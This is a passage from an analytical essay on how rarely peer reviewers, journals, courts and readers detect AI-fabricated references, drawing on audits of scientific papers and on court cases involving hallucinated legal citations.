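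Ansari calls this a systematic failure of peer review. Missing 100 fabrications is certainly a failure, but reviewers could still have caught almost any share of the total. That share would be 20% if they caught 25 others at the same conference, and 90% if they caught 900. Nobody appears to have published a count of fabrications in the 16,285 submissions that the conference did not accept, or of those that authors removed after a reviewer complained.

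Some of the 100 fabrications may not have been in the version that reviewers read. Researchers usually submit a final version after a paper is accepted, and they may add references that a reviewer asked for. This can't explain the more than 50 fabrications that GPTZero found in submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, because those papers were still under review. Some of them had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

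The NeurIPS board told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, according to a board statement quoted in the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). It is unclear whether reviewers were meant to look up every reference or only report anything that seemed odd, or how many reports they made.

Most reviewers probably never received a paper with a fabricated reference. About 1.1% of the papers that GPTZero scanned contained at least one, so a reviewer assigned five of them had about a 5% chance of receiving an affected paper. If each paper had about 39 references, the average in the larger audit by Xu and colleagues, roughly one reference in 1,900 was fabricated. At two minutes per reference, a reviewer would need about 63 hours of checking, on average, to find a fabricated one.

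### How Yin and colleagues counted fabrications

In May 2026, Yin and colleagues published the study that comes closest to measuring a detection rate in ordinary conditions. They took 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

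Their software searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and the software searched again with cleaner versions of the remaining titles. This left 1.54% without a match, which the researchers looked for on Google Scholar.

Gaps in databases and garbled titles left some real references unmatched even before chatbots, and the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022. Yin and colleagues therefore treated that earlier share as their method's normal error rate and counted only the excess above it. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before chatbots and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.3 percentage points to language models.

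By August 2025, when the data ended, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers assumed that the trends continued until December, and so estimated 146,932 fabricated references for the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, for which they had examined a random tenth of the papers and apparently multiplied the result by ten.

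The method doesn't label individual references as real or fabricated, so it has no error rate for them. Its accuracy depends on whether the normal rate of errors in references stayed the same after 2022. If the share of real but untraceable works in PubMed Central had risen by 0.1 percentage points for some unrelated reason, more than a third of the apparent fabrications there would be real works.

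Other features of the method push the estimate down. A real title with invented authors counts as a match. An invented title also counts as a match if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it, so a fabrication is no longer counted once enough people have copied it. Yin and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound. I think that is probably right, since the excess was also larger in fields and papers with more signs of machine-assisted writing.

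### What moderation and journals remove

ArXiv doesn't use peer review, but moderators screen submissions with the help of software and reject some of them. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, references in these manuscripts were 4.5 times as likely to be fabricated as references in accepted manuscripts. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references passed moderation.

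Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and they probably rejected most of the manuscripts containing the other 21.2% for other faults, so that figure is not a detection rate. Rejecting manuscripts at random would also have removed some fabrications. If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references, so random rejection would have removed about 6% of the fabricated ones.

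The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published. Those versions still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references. Journals, reviewers and authors had together removed the other 14.7%.

Even this small figure may overstate how much reviewers noticed. Authors may have found some of the errors themselves, or cut a paragraph and its references to shorten the paper. To tell how much of the 14.7% was due to detection, we would need to know how many genuine references also disappeared between preprint and publication.

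The figure may also be too low. The comparison leaves out papers that were never published because an editor rejected them over a fabricated reference. Some of the unmatched references may also have been real works, which nobody had any reason to remove. If 30% of them were real and all of those stayed in, the journals would have removed 21% of the fabrications.

Still, the hit rate of an individual reviewer must have been very low for these papers. Suppose that reviewers were responsible for every removal, that each paper had three of them and that they worked independently. Each reviewer would then have caught only about 5% of the fabrications:

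1 − 0.853^(1/3) ≈ 0.05

The tenth of biomedical journals with the highest impact had markedly fewer fabricated references and the lowest tenth had markedly more, but between them the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. The differences at the extremes may have more to do with authors than with reviewers. People who cited non-existent works tended to have published much less than others in their field, and papers by large teams had fewer fabrications, perhaps because more people read the draft.

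### Two audits of the same archive

Topaz and colleagues' audit in The Lancet also covered PubMed Central, but it looked for individual fabrications. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier and flagged mismatches. After several filters to reduce false alarms, it searched four databases for the remaining titles. It counted a reference as fabricated if no database had the title, and as an ordinary error if one had it under another identifier.

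This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Of the references it flagged as fabricated, 91% really were.

News reports about the increase have mixed up two measures. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), a press release from Topaz's university, gives the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The other common measure is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, such as one in 277. The table converts both to the same scale.

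| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Affected papers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 51.3 (end of the year) | 21.8 (whole year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 56.9 | 36.1 |

The well-known "12-fold" increase refers to the middle column and covers 2023 to the end of 2025. The share of affected papers grew about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, mistakenly illustrates the 12-fold figure with the shares of affected papers.

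Review articles, which summarise other research, had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other types. These rates must also count affected papers rather than fabricated references. There were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers across the whole audit, and the two rates could average that only if about 95% of the papers were review articles. The overall rate of affected papers, 11.4 per 10,000, is consistent with a much smaller share of review articles.

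The two audits' counts of fabricated references differ greatly. Yin and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. As a share of references, Yin and colleagues' estimate is roughly 20 times the Lancet rate for the end of that year.

Part of the explanation is probably that the Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology. The audit verified 97.1 million of about 126 million references. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference would enter the audit only if somebody had given it another paper's identifier or a made-up one. Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed, so their count could be far too low. The estimate by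 Yin and colleagues could be too high if genuine but untraceable works became more common. I think an undercount in the Lancet audit is the more likely explanation, but neither audit can show which is right.

Peer review had usually failed to remove these references. In one extreme case, a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. They named real urologists, fitted the narrow subject and were dated 2023 or 2024. One might have expected a specialist reviewer to know most of the recent work on such a small topic and to question 18 unfamiliar papers.

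Readers rarely forced a correction after publication. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Even a person named in a fabricated reference may not find out. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article and wrote to six scholars it had falsely cited. One of them, Sarah Richardson of Harvard, could have recognised the error more easily than almost anyone, but she learned of it from the editor's email.

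### An expert's own mistake

Topaz began the audit after nearly publishing a fabricated reference himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, and the chatbot had added a source that didn't exist. He told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he knew about hallucinations and had deliberately checked all the citations, but still missed this one after several rounds of revision and checking. The journal's editor then questioned the reference.

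CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* adds that the reference had already passed several layers of peer review. So an author who was looking for the problem missed it, the reviewers missed it or didn't mention it, and an editor found it.

It isn't clear from these accounts how Topaz checked the citations or what made the editor suspicious. The timing of the check may have mattered more than the checker's skill. If the chatbot added the reference during late polishing, even a careful earlier check could not have found it. An author who uses a chatbot to edit a paper therefore needs to check the references again after the last edit.

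### Do reviewers look at the references?

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and report that 76.7% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references. That figure comes from the 30 people who answered the questions for reviewers, not from all 94 valid responses. Seven of the 30 said they checked the reference section carefully, 18 said they skimmed it and five said they didn't check it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the 76.7% runs from about 59% to 88%.

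The sample wasn't representative either. Xu and colleagues posted the survey on social media and emailed 300 researchers picked at random from conference committees and author lists. They also thank friends and colleagues for passing it on. They don't say how many responses came from each route, and people who worry about false citations may have been more willing to reply. Many respondents were also junior. Fourteen had published nothing, and 46 had published one to five papers.

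On a question that allowed several answers, 28 of 30 reviewers said they looked for missing citations to important work, but only ten said they looked at whether the cited papers existed. Half had rarely or never clicked on an identifier link to check that a paper was real.

Most reviewers read a reference list to see what is missing. A fabricated reference does not stand out in such a search, and it may even help the authors, because an extra title on the right subject makes the list look more complete.

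The answers may also overstate how diligent reviewers are. If 23% of reviewers checked references carefully, a paper with three reviewers would have a 55% chance of getting at least one careful check, and a paper with five a 74% chance. If careful checks exposed most fabrications, journals and conferences should remove at least half of them, but Yin and colleagues found that journals removed about 15%. The comparison is loose because the fields differ, but it suggests that a "careful" check often doesn't include looking up each title.

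Four fifths of the reviewers said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission, but many of them may never have been sent one. If 1% of papers contain a fabricated reference, someone who has reviewed 20 papers has only about an 18% chance of having seen one.

People who notice a suspicious reference may not report it. Xu and colleagues asked all 94 respondents what they would do about one in a published paper, and 44% of the answers were either to check it privately and take no action or to ignore it. Public records of errors would then miss some fabricated references that people had spotted.

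### What it costs to look

Xu and colleagues also audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Software compared about 2.2 million references with databases and flagged 2,530 whose titles it couldn't match. Sixteen people then spent about a month looking these up by hand.

| Result of the manual check | References |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 1,301 |
| Not an academic source, such as a website | 490 |
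| Untraceable | 603 |
| Real work with incorrect details | 136 |

The last two groups make up the 739 references that the researchers call invalid. To find them, the team had to rule out 1,791 false alarms, even though software had already narrowed the search by a factor of almost 900. Each person checked about 160 references, or seven or eight per working day, presumably alongside other work. Some took far longer than a quick search. The team went through the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference on operating systems before deciding that a paper called "Heimdallr", supposedly published there, didn't exist.

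A reviewer who looks up a reference may still be falsely reassured. One paper on detecting tampered computer chips had an entry in Google Scholar and a consistent group of researchers citing it, but the journal's archive contained no such article. Yin and colleagues found a growing number of these entries, which Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite the work.

Reviewers missed invalid references well before chatbots could have written them. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Many of the older cases were human errors. One wrong title for a well-known method called AugMix appeared in 16 papers, probably because a widely used website's "cite" button gave that title. Reviewers repeatedly missed the error, which they could have caught by checking the actual paper.

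### Unable to tell, or not looking?

The evidence as a whole suggests that reviewers miss fabricated references mainly because they don't look them up. The survey, the long history of simple errors that nobody corrected, and the two NeurIPS references with placeholder text such as "Firstname Lastname" all support this. Unless the authors added those two references after the reviews, the most likely explanation is that no reviewer paid attention to them.

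Reviewers and editors also find fabrications when they have reason to look. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2026) reported that reviewers had found many non-existent references in submissions to its 2026 conference, and that the organisers had rejected those submissions without further review. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. The editor uses plagiarism software to pick out suspicious references and then checks them by hand.

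None of this shows that experts could recognise fabrications by reading. An outsider can't tell whether a reviewer skimmed the references and found the false ones plausible, or didn't read them at all. The Lancet audit found that most fabrications had correct formatting, real researchers' names and suitable subjects, so reading more slowly might have helped very little.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding fabricated references to manuscripts and dividing reviewers into three groups. The first would assess the paper as usual, the second would read the reference list for fabrications without searching, and the third would look up every title. The first group's results would show whether reviewers catch fabrications in normal reviewing, and the second's would show whether attention alone is enough to catch them.

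In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 91.5% of respondents said that authors were mainly responsible for the authenticity of references, and only 3.2% named reviewers. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz calls it unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference, and proposes that publishers run automatic checks before review. This seems right to me, because few people have a reviewer's knowledge of the field, and searching for titles doesn't require it.

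### What changed in 2026

Conferences and journals have started to shift reference checking away from reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, NeurIPS and ICLR both treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting or retracting a paper. GPTZero's chief executive said that ICLR had hired the company to check submissions (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The publisher Frontiers has built a tool that flags hallucinated references and other problems when authors submit a paper.

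The ACL conference provides the clearest evidence of what reviewers miss. Its reviewers caught many fabricated references, but the organisers then checked the final versions of the accepted papers and found over 100 that still cited non-existent works. The threat of rejection and the reviewers' efforts were therefore not enough to keep these references out, although some authors may have added them after review. If ACL published how many papers it rejected for fabricated references, researchers could estimate what share of the affected papers its reviewers caught.

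Reviewers may not be able to rely on chatbots to check references for them. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit and asked which were real. On average, the models rejected 46% of the invalid references but also 70% of the valid ones, which is worse than guessing. The models were from 2025, and the researchers' settings may not have given them full access to web search, so newer systems that look up each title may do much better.

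No study seems to have measured whether the new rules reduce the number of fabricated references in published papers. The Lancet rate was still rising in the first seven weeks of 2026, but this doesn't show whether rules introduced that year work. Biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so most of the papers published in those weeks were submitted in 2025.

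## Fabricated citations in court filings and commissioned reports

Peer reviewers gain little by looking up a reference, but lawyers can ruin an opponent's argument by showing that one of the *authorities* it cites (mostly earlier court decisions) is fabricated. One might therefore expect opposing lawyers to catch most fabricated authorities.

Legal authorities are also easy to look up with the right subscription. A US citation such as 995 F.2d 348 gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page, so it normally leads either to a decision or to nothing. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested chatbots for *Who Checks the Citations?*, they found this citation attached to a case called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas. It belongs to Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., as anyone who looked it up would have seen at once.

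Checking a citation is harder without a subscription to a commercial database. According to the same study, these databases can charge up to $100 per query, and the free alternative, CourtListener, returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations the researchers used to test automatic checkers. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated. A person representing themselves in court could easily make the same mistake.

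### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, opposing counsel and the court both challenged the citations. The lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

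In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had not corrected the error when they had the chance. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have since continued to treat false citations as a professional's failure to check sources rather than an excusable fault of the tool.

### What the database of court cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database grew from 690 cases in mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025)) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026)).

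Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Not all of the cases involve fabricated references. Of the 2,203 cases listed in October, 933 (42%) included a real authority cited for something it did not support, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

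The database misses fabricated citations that nobody noticed, those that a lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them, and many that appear only in obscure rulings. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal database Westlaw.

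These gaps make trends hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rapid growth in 2025, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But this argument only rules out better searching by Charlotin. If judges and lawyers became more alert in 2025, they would have caught more new fabrications, but there would still be no decisions for Charlotin to find about the ones they missed in 2023.

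The number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. Part of the decline is probably due to delays in recording cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it contains only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older. More late additions could narrow the gap between the first and third quarters, though they may not close it.

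Better models could plausibly explain the rest, but the evidence from legal work is mixed. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. They didn't test any models from 2026, which may well do better.

People without a lawyer account for most of the recorded cases. The legal data vendor Vaquill counted 885 self-represented litigants and 587 lawyers among the 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026. Of the 100 entries in a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64 involve people representing themselves and 18 involve lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that such figures don't establish which group makes more errors. Judges may also check a filing more closely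 when it comes from someone with no legal training.

### Who noticed the false authorities?

Nobody seems to have published how often opposing lawyers, judges and clerks each catch fabricated citations. Charlotin's database has columns for the party, the AI tool, the type of hallucination and the penalty, but none for who noticed the error. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined the court orders in 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Opposing counsel, the court or both had identified the errors, but Pfefferkorn did not count how often each did so.

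Opposing lawyers have caught fabricated citations in individual cases. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer found six non-existent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's side called them formatting errors and cited more fake cases in its defence, eventually bringing the total to 23.

Opposing lawyers sometimes miss fabricated citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes several cases in which the court had to find the errors itself. In Landberg v. City of New York (2026), an injury claim, appeal judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in the claimant's brief and ten other citations that misrepresented the law. Neither the landowner's lawyer nor the city's had raised the problem. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but focused on the part that concerned the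 city.

In Perez-Castillo v. Blanche (2026), roughly half of the cases cited in a brief either did not exist or were attributed to the wrong court. The government's lawyers had not pointed this out, and the judges told them their own brief would have been stronger if they had.

A lawyer can often defeat the other side's argument without looking up every case it cites, so the incentive to check is weaker than it first appears. The defendants in Landberg won in the trial court and again on appeal. Checking also takes time that somebody has to pay for, and a lawyer who expects to win anyway may see little point in it.

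Sometimes neither side checks its own citations. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a federal case in Mississippi, out-of-state lawyers on both sides drafted filings with hallucinated citations, and their local co-counsel approved them. The judge found the errors and removed every lawyer from the case (Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*).

These examples can't be used to work out proportions, because the people who wrote about them chose them to illustrate a problem. Someone could get the proportions by reading the decisions in Charlotin's database and recording who first questioned each citation. That count would cover only detected fabrications, and would probably undercount those caught by opposing lawyers, since a quick withdrawal may leave no decision to record.

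### A trial court adopts two invented cases

In Georgia, a trial court issued an order that relied on two fictitious cases, according to the appeal ruling in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). A woman had asked the court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before publishing a notice of the case instead of delivering the papers. The husband's lawyer cited the two cases in a response, and the court then rejected her request in an order that the same lawyer had apparently drafted.

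Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains. A false authority can easily go unnoticed in these orders because the judge may expect the lawyer to have checked the draft. Watkins made no finding about how the cases got into the order, but whoever reviewed it before it was issued evidently didn't look them up or didn't act on the result.

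The wife pointed out the fabricated citations when she appealed. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were hallucinated or had nothing to do with the argument. The brief used one of them to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal. The appeal judges searched for that case by name, citation and what it had supposedly decided, and found nothing.

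A Georgia lawyer might have become suspicious of that citation just by reading it, because it conflicted with settled law. The invented case awarded fees under a law that does not cover appeals, as the state's courts had held for more than 30 years. The judges cancelled the trial court's order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer who cited the case $2,500, the most they could impose.

### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

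In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Both judges later wrote letters explaining what had happened for Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Judge Neals (2025), in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July. According to Grassley's (2025) letter to Neals, they had found quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, cases whose outcomes the opinion misreported as the opposite, and two statements that the defendants were not alleged to have made. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July.

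Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His staff normally review every draft and run it through citation-checking software, but somebody filed an early draft by mistake before these checks.

Judge Wingate (2025), in Mississippi, gave a similar explanation for an order of 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and the court had filed the draft without the usual review. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The state's attorney general asked for a correction on the defendants' behalf, and Wingate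 replaced the order on 23 July.

The CorMedix opinion contained false quotations and unsupported citations, while most of the errors the committee lists for the Mississippi order concerned the facts of the case. The defendants' lawyers could have recognised some of these errors without looking anything up, because they knew who the parties were and what their clients had said. To catch the false quotations from other decisions, they had to check those decisions.

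If the judges' accounts are right, we can learn little from the orders about how well court staff spot hallucinations, because the staff who should have checked the drafts never did. The accounts deserve some caution because both judges were defending themselves to a Senate committee, and their letters, dated one day apart, share several sentences almost word for word. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it was filed.

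Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. Staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, so this step should expose fabricated references even if the reviewer is in a hurry. Somebody still has to read the printout to find out whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for.

### Reports with no opposing side

Readers of a consultant's report usually aren't trying to defeat an opponent, as lawyers are, and may never look at the references. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte on the department's welfare compliance system. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it contained false references, and the press covered this in August. Deloitte corrected the report in October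 and agreed to refund part of its fee.

Rudge told the Associated Press that the first error to stand out was a book attributed to a law professor at Rudge's university, on a subject outside the professor's field. This is a rare documented case of someone recognising a fabricated reference by reading it. Recognising it depended on knowing the professor's work, and Deloitte and the department had already let the report through.

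*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, June 2026) reported a similar problem at another large consultancy. The article also included a warning from GPTZero, the company that found the fabrications in NeurIPS papers, about the rise of hallucinated citations.

Expert evidence in court is also commissioned, but the other side has a reason to attack it. In a copyright case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, an expert for Anthropic cited an article that did not exist. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* recounts that the expert's side had used Claude to format the references, and Claude had garbled a real one. The real article was traced, but the judge called the error a "serious concern". Checking the sources before the final edit would not have been enough, as with the reference that a chatbot added to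 Topaz's commentary.

### Why the cases give no hit rate

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 American entries then in Charlotin's database, which comes to roughly one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that this includes only the hallucinations somebody caught. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

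recorded cases = affected cases × share noticed × share of noticed cases that enter the database

The database has 1,492 US entries, but the total number of affected cases and the share that people notice are unknown. If every noticed case entered the database, people could have noticed half of about 3,000 affected cases or 1% of about 149,000. If many noticed cases never enter the database, people could be catching far more than the total suggests.

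Comparing courts with journals by how often they act on a fabricated reference would also be unfair. Charlotin selected cases because a court had addressed the problem, so nearly every case in the database shows a court doing so. Topaz and colleagues searched for fabrications whether or not anybody had complained, and their audit found that publishers had rarely acted on the affected papers.

The court cases show that lawyers and court staff can miss fabricated authorities, and that people who look them up can expose them, sometimes within days. To find out how often opposing lawyers or judges catch fabrications, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings, look up every authority, and read the rest of each court file to see whether anyone had objected.

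Software could do much of the initial search for fabricated citations. Liu and colleagues planted non-existent cases in excerpts from real briefs, and four of the five models they ran with search tools found more than 80% of these cases. One of these models also found more than ten citation errors that the people who wrote the briefs had made years before chatbots were available.
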